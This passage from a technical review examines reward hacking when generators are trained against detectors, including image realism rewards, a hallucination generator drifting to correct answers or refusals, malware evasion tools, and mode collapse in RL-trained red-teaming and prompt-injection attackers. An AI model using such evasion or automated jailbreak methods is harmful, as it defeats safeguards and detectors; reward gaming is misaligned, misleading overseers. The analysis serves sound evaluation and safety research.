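| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. When it was combined with HPS in the smaller model, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and aesthetics fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in aesthetics to less exaggerated colour. Aesthetics didn't fall when ArtifactReward was combined with Grounding DINO or ORM, which had never exaggerated the colours.

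Without ArtifactReward, every reward raised the smaller model's realism score above the untrained model's 0.36, despite the distortions. In the larger model, HPS and Grounding DINO lowered the score and ORM raised it. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that even a flawed reward helps. On a second benchmark, which measures how faithful images are to reality, the four rewards barely changed either model's score. The distortions therefore seem to be at least partly faults that the reference model already had and training didn't fix. Models produced all of these benchmark scores, and the study includes no human ratings of the trained generators' images.

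### Penalties and vetoes

ArtifactReward is added to the other reward terms, so a high score on it can make up for a low score on another. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared this design with a veto in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main generator was FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters. When they trained it with a preference model as the only reward, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judge, compared the five versions saved during each run with the original generator. It preferred even the best version only 51% of the time with one preference model and 46% with another.

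Adding terms for prompt match helped a lot, but some faults remained. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the improved generator and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and a photographic look where the prompt had asked for something else, such as a storybook illustration. The second fault arises because the generator has drifted towards realism.

During training, a vision-language model checks each image for these faults. It can spot garbled text from the image alone. To judge changes in the photographic look, it compares the image with one that the generator made from the same prompt before reward training, because a single image doesn't show how far the style has moved.

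Let z be an image's preference score in standard deviations from the batch average, and let v be 1 if the check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The veto replaces z with

z − v·max(z, 0).

The veto lowers a score of 1.2 to 0 if the image has garbled text, and leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Passing the check adds no reward, so the generator can't raise its reward simply by getting better at passing. The judge preferred the trained generator to the untrained one 63% of the time with the veto, and 53% of the time when passing the check was an added reward. With the other preference model, the figures were 57% and 42%.

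The run with no fault checks won 64% of comparisons, and the run with the veto did no better overall. The two runs had different strengths, and averaging their parameters gave a generator that won 66%.

Ban and colleagues also report human preferences from Arena, a public site where people choose between images from two unnamed models. The untrained FLUX.2-dev was rated 1,133, the version without fault checks 1,190, and the averaged version 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means people would choose the averaged version's images over the untrained model's about 60% of the time. The 12-point gap between the last two versions is within the margin of error, so the votes support the training method as a whole but can't show that the fault checks contributed.

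### Detectors as a reward for realism

A synthetic-image detector might be a better proxy for realism than a preference score. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argued in *RealGen* that a more realistic image should contain fewer traces of AI generation and so be harder to flag. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator whose portraits tend to have smooth, oily skin.

The reward used by Ye and colleagues has three terms. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model, evaluates visible content such as skin, hands and background blur. OmniAID, a specialised detector, detects statistical traces such as unusual noise patterns. Long-CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt. The three terms are standardised within a batch and added, so prompt match has the same weight as each detector, whereas Ranganath and Ramesh's text reward does not weight similarity and detection equally.

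The generator was trained on real photographs before any reinforcement learning. A language model that rewrites the user's prompt was also added and trained with the same reward.

Generators like this one start from noise and remove it step by step. Ye and colleagues noticed that shortened or heavily randomised runs produce blurry images, which detectors score inaccurately because their training data contained few like them. They therefore score only images from complete runs, which are closer to the inputs the detectors were built for.

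The table gives the results on a set of 1,000 captions. For the detectors, the figure is the average probability of "real", in percent.

| Measure | In the reward? | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | yes | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID | yes | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort | no | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 as detector | no | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
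| GPT-5 picks the image over a real photograph | no | 12.6 | 43.4 | 50.2 |

Scores rose on the two detectors in the reward and on the held-out detector, Effort. When GPT-5 was asked whether a generated image or a real photograph looked more realistic, it chose the generated one 43% of the time, up from 13%. Training with a preference reward instead brought that figure to 19% or 23%, depending on the reward, and slightly lowered the Effort score.

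An image can fool a detector and still look fake. In Awad and colleagues' tests, detectors caught under 1% of altered fakes that were almost identical to the originals, so if an original had an extra finger, the altered version would have had it too.

Ye and colleagues ran the same tests on 13 other generators, so we can also check how well each detector's score tracks realism. Across those 13, the correlation between score and win rate against real photographs is 0.72 for Forensic-Chat, 0.70 for OmniAID and 0.12 for Effort. GPT-Image-1, for example, won 34% of its comparisons with photographs, yet its Effort score was lower than that of SDXL, an older model that won 9%.

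The rise on Effort therefore shows that evasion transferred, but it is weak evidence of realism. The two detectors in the reward were better proxies from the start, which may largely explain why the training went well. However, thirteen generators is a small sample, and the judge, GPT-5, may respond to the same cues as Forensic-Chat because both are vision-language models.

### What may separate the cases

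RealGen differs from the generators that went wrong in several ways, and its experiments don't isolate most of them.

Using two unlike detectors should help, because a trick that fools a detector of statistical traces won't necessarily fool one that judges hands and skin. But Ye and colleagues' comparison of rewards doesn't include a run with only one of the detectors.

The prompt-match term probably made less difference. The Long-CLIP score rose only from 86.3 to 86.8, but it was also about 86.2 in the runs with preference rewards.

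The initial training on real photographs is a more serious complication. The 14.9 and 13% in the comparison are for the original FLUX.1-dev, so the gains include any contribution from the photographs before the detectors were used.

RealGen's training was also short, at about 230 steps, while Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000. Step counts aren't comparable between such different set-ups, but RealGen's evasion was mild. The detector Effort still gave its average image only a 32% chance of being real, whereas StealthRL's rewrites evaded three of four text detectors almost completely. RealGen's training may have stopped before the decline that Gao and colleagues found under further optimisation.

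Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *PortraitGen*, where they retrained RealGen and several other methods for portraits. On a score from 0 to 2 that penalises AI artifacts, RealGen scored 0.73, against 0.63 for the original FLUX.1-dev, but its clarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.87. They report that RealGen reduced oily skin but still produced distorted bodies. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method and built the scoring model themselves, so their test isn't neutral either.

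One would expect better skin with bad hands if a detector's score depends more on the look of a photograph than on anatomy. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) examined one detector and found that, among images of the same class, its score varied with photographic style, such as framing and clarity. The correlations were at most about 0.33 and don't prove that the detector uses those features. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that fakes from a generator steered by detectors keep their visual realism, but supports this with example images.

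### Putting photographs in the training group

Li and colleagues think the underlying problem is that reinforcement learning uses no real photographs. They therefore add one to each training group, which then contains eleven generated images and a photograph that fits the prompt. They use inversion to work out a sequence of denoising steps by which the generator could have produced the photograph, and training can then make that sequence more likely.

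Part of the reward comes from a detector, a vision-language model fine-tuned on 30,000 pairs of portraits, one real and one generated, to pick the image that looks more artificial. It was right about 96% of the time. While the generator trains, the detector compares every pair of images in the group and rewards each image by the share of its comparisons that it wins. A second model scores each image for content, lighting, clarity and composition.

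Training with these rewards but no photographs lowered the artifact score from the untrained generator's 0.63 to 0.51, so the images got worse. Training with photographs and older preference rewards gave 0.61, and training with photographs and these rewards gave 0.97.

Li and colleagues explain that the images in a group were too similar, so the reward models gave them nearly uniform scores, which left little signal for training. The detector was probably also being used on inputs unlike its training data. It was trained on pairs of one real and one generated image, but none of the 66 pairs in a group of twelve generated images is of that kind. Replacing one image with a photograph makes 11 of the 66 pairs the kind it was trained on. The drop to 0.51 is still odd, because the model that produced this score was part of the reward.

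### Updating the reward during training

The detectors in these experiments stayed fixed while the generator changed. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, brought back the discriminator's turn from generative adversarial networks. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore, a preference model, as the reward, and kept a set of reference images. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the references, they took it as a sign of reward hacking and updated PickScore's last layers to reduce

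−log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated)),

averaged over both sets. Suppose the references score 0.6 and the generated images 0.9. The two parts of the loss are 0.51 and 2.30, so most of the pressure is on lowering the generated images' inflated scores.

In 70% of comparisons, twelve expert evaluators preferred the image quality of this generator to that of one trained on a fixed PickScore. But the two generators scored almost the same on PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, compared with 21.70 for the untrained model. Mao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the fixed reward, which held the score down to 21.84 and produced worse images than their method.

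The updates only partly fixed PickScore, and evaluators still found that training on it reduced image quality relative to the untrained model. Mao and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which replaces PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. The classifier learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones and gets ten updates for each update of the generator. The generator trained this way beat the untrained model on quality, prompt match and aesthetics, the last by 72% to 28%.

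Even with the updates, the generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. The best discriminator in the idealised adversarial game would never score them higher, so the reward always lagged somewhat behind the generator.

A bigger limitation is that Mao and colleagues used images from another generator, Qwen-Image, as references instead of photographs, so the reward trained Stable Diffusion 3 to resemble Qwen-Image. In Ye and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 chose Qwen-Image's output over a real photograph only 18% of the time. The method could use photographs as references, but the human ratings here are evidence about quality and taste, not realism.

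Someone testing a detector would also have to change the design, because after the detector's first update the reward is no longer the score of the detector under test. One solution is to keep that detector frozen and add a second, regularly updated discriminator that rewards resemblance to real images.

### People and models as judges of realism

Few of these studies asked people whether training against detectors makes images look more real. The votes in Ban and colleagues' study measure general preference. Li and colleagues had five undergraduates rate realism on 100 pairs of images. The students preferred PortraitGen, but they compared it only with the untrained FLUX.1-dev and a method trained on preference rewards, not with RealGen. Ye and colleagues mention human evaluations in a supplement, but all the realism figures in the main paper come from detectors and GPT-5.

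*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) argues that model judges make it practical to collect thousands of judgements under a fixed protocol, and recommends reading their scores as relative rankings. On that reading, GPT-5's verdict is good evidence that RealGen's images look more realistic than FLUX.1-dev's, but much weaker evidence that people would mistake 43% of RealGen's images for photographs.

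Human judgments also need careful interpretation. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people tried to tell real images from synthetic ones in ten categories of legal evidence. They identified 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, which is related to the generator that supplied Mao and colleagues' references, but only about half of those from the generators that were hardest to detect. They also mistook more than a quarter of the real images for synthetic ones in every category, including 51% of the real receipts.

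A human test of a detector-trained generator has to include real photographs. If people flag 50% of the generated images as fake, the images could be fooling them half the time, or they could be flagging half of everything, including real photographs. The generated images pass only if people flag them about as often as real photographs of the same subjects.

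## Samples that leave the class the detector looks for

A generator can avoid detection by producing something that the detector ought to let through. This raises both the reward and the apparent evasion rate, although the detector has made no error. By contrast, a detector that misses a portrait with six fingers or a garbled machine-written essay has made an error, because the image is still synthetic and the essay is still machine-written.

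Producing samples outside the target class is often the easiest way for a generator to earn the reward, because a competent detector gives those samples its lowest scores. This incentive grows as the detector improves. For example, a generator could get past a perfect detector of unsupported claims only by writing accurate answers.

How easily a generator's samples can leave the class depends on what defines the class. Anything a language model writes counts as AI-written, however bad it is, so samples in the text experiments could hardly leave the class. An unsupported claim, an edited photograph or a malicious program belongs to its class because of what it contains or does, and training can change the samples until they no longer belong.

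### A generator that learned to answer correctly

The clearest case is the generator that Yang and colleagues trained to write unsupported claims. Its instruction asks for a fluent, plausible answer that contradicts the given passages or adds something they don't support. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public set of questions with short, known answers. The detector starts from the same base model as the generator and lists any unsupported parts of the answer. When trained with only the detector reward described earlier, which is highest for answers that the detector catches in just one run out of ten, the generator drifted to accurate answers. The detector correctly found little or nothing wrong with them, so the generator received a high reward. The drift also threatened the next stage of the project, because the system labels everything the generator writes as unsupported and trains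 the detector on it.

Yang and colleagues responded with a reward gate. An answer can earn the detector reward only if it passes at least one of two checks:

- **The correct answer is absent.** A program looks for the known answer in the response. A language model then checks whether the response gives the same answer in another form, such as an abbreviation.
- **A new named entity appears.** A standard language-processing program lists the named entities (such as people, places and dates) in the response, the question and the passages. The response passes if it contains one that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

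The generator then found another way out, which was to refuse to answer or to write something empty. A refusal doesn't contain the correct answer, so it passes the first check, but it doesn't make the kind of false claim that the detector is looking for either. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty. Keywords identify refusals, and a language model judges whether a response evades the question. The full reward is

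r = −1, if the response is trivial;
r = g·r_d, otherwise.

Here r_d is the detector reward, and g is 1 if the response passes at least one check and 0 if it passes neither.

Yang and colleagues say that a response failing both checks is penalised, but their formula gives it 0. The difference matters because GRPO calculates advantages relative to the group. Suppose five of eight responses are trivial and get −1, two are accurate and get 0, and one is a false claim that gets 0.3. The mean reward is −0.59, so the accurate responses have a normalised advantage of about +1.1, and training makes them more likely. This stops once trivial responses become rare, because a reward of 0 is then below the mean. A negative reward for failing both checks would avoid the problem from the start.

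### What the safeguards changed

Yang and colleagues tested the safeguards by removing them, using a four-billion-parameter model. They evaluated each version on 500 held-out samples, counted the responses with a positive reward and averaged those rewards. They also read ten randomly chosen responses from each version and counted how many actually contained an unsupported claim.

| Safeguards in the reward | Responses with positive reward | Their average reward | Really unsupported, out of ten read |
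|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and penalty | 91 of 500 | 0.288 | 9 |
| Gate only | 277 of 500 | 0.333 | 7 |
| Penalty only | 500 of 500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Neither | 500 of 500 | 1.000 | 0 |

Without the gate, the generator earned a perfect reward even though none of the ten responses was a valid sample. The penalty for trivial answers didn't help on its own, because an accurate answer isn't trivial.

Ten responses are enough to tell 0 from 9, but they give only rough estimates of the actual rates. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as 31%. The gap between nine and seven could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that the penalty makes the samples more valid. The penalty also cut the number of rewarded responses from 277 to 91. If the ten responses came from the rewarded ones, about 194 of the 277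 were valid without the penalty and 82 of the 91 with it. The penalty would then have removed more valid samples than invalid ones.

The generator with both safeguards had an average reward of 0.288, which means the detector caught the rewarded claims in about seven runs out of ten. So this generator had mostly found claims that the detector usually catches. The far higher rewards in the other two rows came from answers that contained nothing to catch.

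The figure of 1.000 doesn't fit the published formula, which caps the reward at 0.9 and gives zero to any answer that the detector never flags. The simplest explanation is that the zero rule was not active in the ungated runs, so every accurate answer earned the full reward. If so, the ablation removed the zero rule as well as the gate. With the rule active, accurate answers would have earned a reward only if the detector sometimes flagged them by mistake, and the generator might have drifted more slowly.

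### Photographs that barely change

Bao and colleagues use a gate to stop their photo editor from drifting in a similar way, by leaving photographs nearly untouched. The reward is

r = d, if s ≥ 0.7;
r = 0, otherwise.

A separate model rates how well the edit follows the instruction, giving the score s from 0 to 1. The value d is 0 if the detector correctly labels both the original photograph and the edited one, and 1 if it mislabels either.

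To see what the gate did, Bao and colleagues repeated the first round of generator training without it. The new generator's images passed the instruction check 9.6 percentage points less often, and the median edit was 27% smaller, yet the images fooled the detector slightly more often. Retraining on these images made the detector worse. This drift is much milder than the collapse in Yang and colleagues' experiment, possibly because it had only one round to develop.

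Because of how d is defined, the generator also gets full credit for any edit that passes the gate, even one the detector catches, if the detector mistakes the original photograph for a fake. Bao and colleagues chose this to collect photographs that the detector wrongly flags, but it means the reward doesn't measure evasion. At that stage their detector recognised only 59% of the real photographs in one outside benchmark. If it did no better on the training photographs, about four in ten would have earned the generator full credit for any edit that passed the gate, whether or not the detector caught it.

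As with AI-polished essays, whether a barely edited photograph is a valid sample depends on the detector's stated use. A detector meant to find any AI processing should flag it, but a newspaper checking whether someone has altered the scene would not want it flagged.

### Malware that no longer works

Researchers who test malware detectors ran into this problem earlier. Many detectors examine a program file without running it, and a tester can alter the file until the detector no longer flags it. If the altered program no longer works, it can't do any harm, and the detector hasn't missed any malware.

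*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early reward-trained system. The agent chooses changes to a Windows program from a fixed list. It earns a reward of 10 if the detector then labels the file harmless and 0 if not. The reward has no term for whether the program still works, because Anderson and colleagues chose changes that should preserve its function "by construction". When they ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked properly. They learned from the developers of their file-editing software that it may not handle unusual uses of the file format, which are common in malware.

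Some earlier searches checked every variant by comparing its behaviour with the original's in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious programs). Anderson and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing. They allowed 50,000 changes in each training run, and at four minutes per check, a single machine would need about 139 days to check them all.

Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, tested each kind of change once, before training. They used 100 harmless programs, since malware may behave differently when it recognises a sandbox. They ran each program three times before and three times after a single change, and compared three records of its behaviour: the system functions it called, the processes it started, and its matches with a list of known behaviour patterns. A changed program counted as valid if at least two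 of the three records each agreed at least 95% with one from the original program.

The table gives the results for four tools, each of which offers several kinds of change.

| Tool | Kinds of change tested | Valid programs out of 100, worst kind | Median | Best kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gym-malware (Anderson and colleagues) | 11 | 4 | 73 | 100 |
| Pesidious | 4 | 42 | 87 | 99 |
| MAB-Malware | 7 | 75 | 99 | 100 |
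| AMG (Kozák and colleagues) | 10 | 66 | 100 | 100 |

Five of the eleven kinds of change in Anderson and colleagues' tool broke more than three quarters of the programs. The tools share several kinds of change, and the same kind could be safe in one tool but break programs in another, so the fault often lay in the tool's implementation. A description of a change as harmless is therefore poor evidence that it leaves programs working.

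Even if single changes rarely break a program, the final file may not work, because a generator may make many changes. Kozák and colleagues' agent could make up to 50. If each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the program, 61% of programs would still work after 50 changes. The share of broken programs should be smaller in practice, because failures probably aren't independent and the agent stops when it evades the detector, but measuring it would require testing the finished files.

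Researchers still skip that test. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five such tools to make nearly 78,000 altered files. Of the files that one well-known classifier flagged before alteration, 98% in one collection and 92% in the other evaded it afterwards. They did not check whether the altered files work, and they acknowledge that some may not. They found that one tool sometimes returned the original file unchanged and sometimes returned the same file for many different inputs. A single file can't do what several different programs did, so most of those duplicates had lost their original function. They removed both kinds of output, but broken files that aren't duplicates are much harder to find.

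### How the strictness of the test changes the result

The most detailed comparison of validity tests is for Android apps. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstated their success because most checked only that an altered app would install and start. *DroidBreaker* applies three increasingly strict tests. The first requires the altered app to build and install. The second runs the app and checks the phone's log for crashes and other errors. The third also requires the altered app to call every security-related system function that the original called. The second and third tests use a physical phone and a program that explores both versions of the app in the same order.

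| Tool | Builds and installs | Runs without errors | Keeps the original's function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

In the first row, every app installed but none ran, so an installation test reveals little about whether an app works. Scano and colleagues repaired that tool, and the paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired version. For ADE, they tested apps that its developers had published, because the tool produced no working output on Scano and colleagues' data. They were also promoting a competing tool, DroidBreaker, which did best. The large differences are still credible, because anyone can check whether an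 app crashes on launch.

AdvDroidZero evaded one detector with 84% of its apps. Counting only working apps lowers the rate to an estimated 48%, which is the raw rate multiplied by the tool's average share of working apps.

The 48% measures how often the tool produces a working app that evades the detector, whereas the detector's evasion rate is the share of working apps that evade it. If 84 of 100 altered apps evade a detector, 56 of the 100 work, and working and evading are unrelated, about 47 apps do both. The detector then misses 47 of the 56 working apps, so its evasion rate is still 84%. But if all 44 broken apps evade, only 40 of the working ones do, and the evasion rate is 71%. Multiplying the two averages gives 47% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

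Reward training makes samples more likely to evade the detector by leaving the class it looks for. If breaking a program also makes it look harmless, a reward for evasion alone favours broken programs, and their share grows as training continues.

### Testing the gates

Each of these rules is itself a proxy for class membership, so it will pass some invalid samples and reject some valid ones. For Yang and colleagues' two checks, suppose the passages state that Ann Reed designed the town library, that it opened in 1904 and that Reed died in 1931, and the question asks when the library's architect died.

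| Response | Contains an unsupported claim? | Result of the two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reed died in 1941. | Yes | Passes, correctly |
| Reed died in 1931 after a long illness. | Yes, the illness | Fails, wrongly |
| Reed designed the library, which opened in 1904. | No | Passes, wrongly |
| Reed died in 1931, 27 years after the library opened. | No | May pass, wrongly |

The second response fails because it contains the correct answer and no new name. So the rule excludes valid samples in which the main answer is right but a small detail is invented. A detector will probably encounter many of these in ordinary use, so the gate makes the samples less representative even when every sample it passes is valid.

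The third response passes because it leaves out the date, and only the penalty for evasive answers can prevent this. The fourth may pass because a program that recognises dates could treat "27 years" as new, although it follows from the passages. A name spelled differently could cause the same error.

The penalty can also hit the wrong samples. A keyword search for refusals might catch "I'm not certain, but Reed died in 1941", which contains the kind of claim the generator is supposed to write. A refusal can itself be an unsupported claim, such as "The passages don't give the year", which is false here but which the rule treats as empty.

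The generator's own base model checks for other forms of the correct answer and for evasive responses. Yang and colleagues chose it to avoid outside supervision, but this means the generator starts with the same weaknesses as its checker. A shared weakness is likely to have high exposure in Lyu and colleagues' sense, so the generator will probably learn to exploit it first.

Bao and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 applies to how well an edit follows its instruction, which isn't quite the same as whether the photograph is fake. If the instruction asks for a red car and the generator adds a convincing blue van, the photograph has plainly been altered, but the edit may get no reward. If the instruction asks for a slightly brighter sky, a nearly invisible change may pass. An edit scoring 0.69 gets no reward, while one scoring 0.71 gets the same reward as one scoring 1.0, so above the threshold the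 generator has no reason to follow the instruction any better.

The malware tests can also pass apps that no longer work and reject apps that still do. Scano and colleagues' strictest test checks that the same functions appear, but not that the app achieves the same thing, and it can't detect behaviour that starts after the four-minute session. It also rejected two DroidBreaker apps because the recording software couldn't reconstruct their function calls, so these may have been working. Two more failed because the software that unpacks and rebuilds apps damaged them, which it also did when they were rebuilt without changes.

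The algorithm that Kozák and colleagues published uses a looser rule than the one they describe. It adds up matches over all three runs after the change, so a program could pass because a single record matched in two runs.

Programs also don't behave identically each time they run. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of detectors that monitor running Windows programs, executed the original and altered versions of malware five times each and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining 11% may be ordinary variation between runs, which a tester can estimate by comparing two sets of runs of the original program. If those sets matched only 95% of the time, a result of 89% for altered programs would mean that about 94% still worked.

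*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method for training language models in which an auditing model looks for answers that exploit the reward, and a gate lowers the reward of suspected exploits. The paper reports that making the gate stricter at first reduced exploitation and made the answers more useful. Beyond a certain point, exploitation continued to fall, but the gate began to suppress genuine answers. At the best settings, genuine answers kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

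Suppose a gate multiplies the reward by the checker's estimated probability that a sample is genuine, raised to some power. With a power of 2, a sample rated 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, a genuine but unusual sample rated 0.6 keeps 36%, and a sample rated 0.25 keeps 6%. With a power of 4, they keep 66%, 13% and 0.4%. Raising the power therefore mostly reduces the reward for unusual valid samples, which are often the ones a tester most wants to find.

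A gate's error rate can also look small before training and become large afterwards. Suppose that 90% of a generator's answers are accurate at the start, and that the gate wrongly passes one in 100 of them, or 0.9% of all answers. Another 5% of all answers contain unsupported claims that the detector tends to miss, and the gate correctly passes these. The detector rarely flags accurate answers, so those that pass the gate get a higher reward than the valid samples, say 0.9 against 0.6. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the formula for the optimum multiplies their share by e³, or about 20, relative to the valid samples. Accurate answers then make up about 78% of the generator's output, although the gate would still reject 99 out of 100 accurate answers from the original generator.

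A tester therefore needs to check the gate on samples from the trained generator and read more than ten of them. If 90 out of 100 were valid, the true share would probably be between 82% and 95%.

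## Collapse onto a few attacks

A generator's samples can all be valid and fluent but of little use because nearly all are variations of one sample. Researchers have studied this failure, called mode collapse, most closely in language models trained to write prompts that make another model misbehave. In that setting, the model under attack is the system being tested, and a classifier only judges whether each attack worked. Training favours repeating one successful attack in the same way when a detector supplies the reward.

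Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) started this line of research with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts for another, with a toxicity classifier's score for the reply as the reward. They also tried asking a model for such prompts, with and without examples. Beutel and colleagues describe the trade-off that later researchers faced: asking for prompts gives varied attacks that seldom work, while reward training gives attacks that usually work but are nearly identical.

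### Why one success crowds out the rest

The average reward doesn't depend on variety. If ten different prompts each earn a reward of 1, a generator that writes one of them every time gets the same average reward as a generator that writes all ten equally often.

Training breaks such ties in favour of the more common prompt, because it reinforces a prompt only when the generator writes it. Suppose prompt A makes up 3% of the output and prompt B makes up 1%. Both always succeed, and everything else fails. At the start, A is reinforced three times as often as B, so its lead grows, and it then gets an even larger share of the reinforcement. In the simplest model, where each output has its own parameter and training follows the gradient of the average reward, A is about 10 times as common as B by the time half of the outputs succeed, and about 93 times as common by the time 99% do.

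The collapse is more severe when successes are rare. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against language models with strong defences, where almost every early attempt fails. If one prompt in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage is +3.7 and each failed prompt's is −0.27. The next groups contain more variants of the successful prompt and fewer other prompts, so the generator stops exploring before it has found an attack that works widely.

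### Measures of variety

Two measures of prompt diversity are common. SelfBLEU counts the word sequences that each prompt shares with the others in a set. The other measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between the prompts' embeddings.

Diversity scores based on average pairwise similarity can miss a collapse. Suppose a generator alternates between two unrelated templates. Prompts from the same template have a similarity of 0.95 and prompts from different templates have 0.10, so the average is about 0.53 and the diversity score, which is one minus the average, is about 0.47. A second generator writes a thousand different prompts on related subjects, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.55. Its diversity score is 0.45, lower than the first generator's.

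Counting clusters avoids this problem. A program groups prompts with similar embeddings and counts the groups, so the first generator gets a count of two. But the count depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a group and on the number of successful prompts.

### Paying for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward prompts for being new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, did this by adding terms to the KL-penalised objective. (They are a different group from the Hong and colleagues of the image experiments.) The additions for a prompt x are

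−λ_E·log π(x) + λ₁·B_words(x) + λ₂·B_meaning(x).

The first is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the generator spreads its output over many prompts. B_words is the negative of the prompt's SelfBLEU overlap with all earlier prompts, and B_meaning is the negative of its embedding similarity to them.

The novelty terms compare each new prompt with earlier ones, which the entropy bonus does not do. If a generator keeps picking uniformly at random from the same 50 prompts, its entropy stays at log 50, or 3.9 nats, but its novelty reward falls as soon as it starts repeating itself. Consistent with this, the entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly in the experiments and left SelfBLEU diversity unchanged, while the novelty terms raised both.

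Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 (137 million parameters) against several targets of equal or larger size. When the generator extended the opening words of film reviews, the new reward terms increased variety without reducing the share of toxic replies. Against models that follow instructions, the terms increased both. Raising the sampling temperature helped less, and no KL weight the researchers tried gave both variety and success.

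Their usual KL weight, 0.001, was so weak that it could hardly preserve variety by itself. Taken at face value, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of one prompt over another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if the first scores just 0.01 higher on toxicity.

The generator also found 196 prompts that drew replies flagged by the toxicity classifier from the chat version of Llama 2, whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic replies. The four examples in the paper's main table are harmless questions, and the replies read as clumsy but polite corrections. One tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gave it a 94% chance of being toxic. Sixteen people who each had five minutes to provoke the model got no reply that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the method's strength, but people looking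 for real abuse are unlikely to find polite replies that a classifier misreads. At least some of the 196 successes seem to be classifier errors.

Novelty terms also need careful weighting, or they outweigh the rest of the reward. Hong and colleagues used one set of weights throughout and list the need for tuning as a limitation.

### Varied goals and a penalty for padding

Beutel and colleagues handle part of the diversity problem before training. A language model writes a long list of varied goals, or converts existing prompts into goals, and each goal comes with a yes-or-no question for grading. The generator then has to find a prompt for the goal it receives. Its reward also favours staying close to an example prompt for that goal, and because the examples differ, this keeps the generator from drifting toward one prompt.

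This still left the prompts alike in style, with one formula reused for many subjects. So the generator writes several prompts in a row for each goal, and from the second prompt on the reward includes

R_div = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier prompt in the row).

In the full version, the researchers first strip the embeddings of the directions that the goals span. The remainder should reflect style and tactics, so the generator gets no reward for changing the subject.

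The generator learned to satisfy the novelty term easily by adding arbitrary text to its prompts. Beutel and colleagues responded with a length factor that falls from about 1 for short prompts to 0.5 for long ones. Because the reward multiplies its terms, padding a short prompt to the full length halves its reward if the other terms stay the same. The novelty term runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.5 for an average prompt, so padding an average prompt could at best break even. A near repeat with a novelty of 0.1 could still gain from padding if its novelty rose above 0.2.

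The table gives their results on prompts meant to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts. They used OpenAI's moderation model to judge success.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for prompts, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Classifier reward only, as in Perez and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity terms | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
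| Varied goals and closeness to examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with several prompts per goal | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with novelty in style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each remedy recovers some variety, but no trained generator is as varied as the untrained model. The curiosity method's success rate differed greatly among its three training runs. Beutel and colleagues say its prompts look fairly uniform to a person, despite their higher scores. They were promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the printed examples.

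These success rates are based only on the moderation model's verdicts. According to the goal-specific grader, the generator largely ignored its assigned goals, which were meant to make its attacks more varied. The versions with several prompts per goal did produce more varied attacks, but they met the goals least often.

The problem didn't arise in a second experiment, on indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or other data that a model reads while doing a task. There the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. Trained generators succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, against 2% for the untrained model. Their overall diversity stayed at 0.20 to 0.21, close to the untrained model's 0.23, but their style diversity fell from 0.78 to between 0.50 and 0.62. When generic attacks can't satisfy the success term, varied goals seem to protect the range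 of subjects well but the range of styles less well.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

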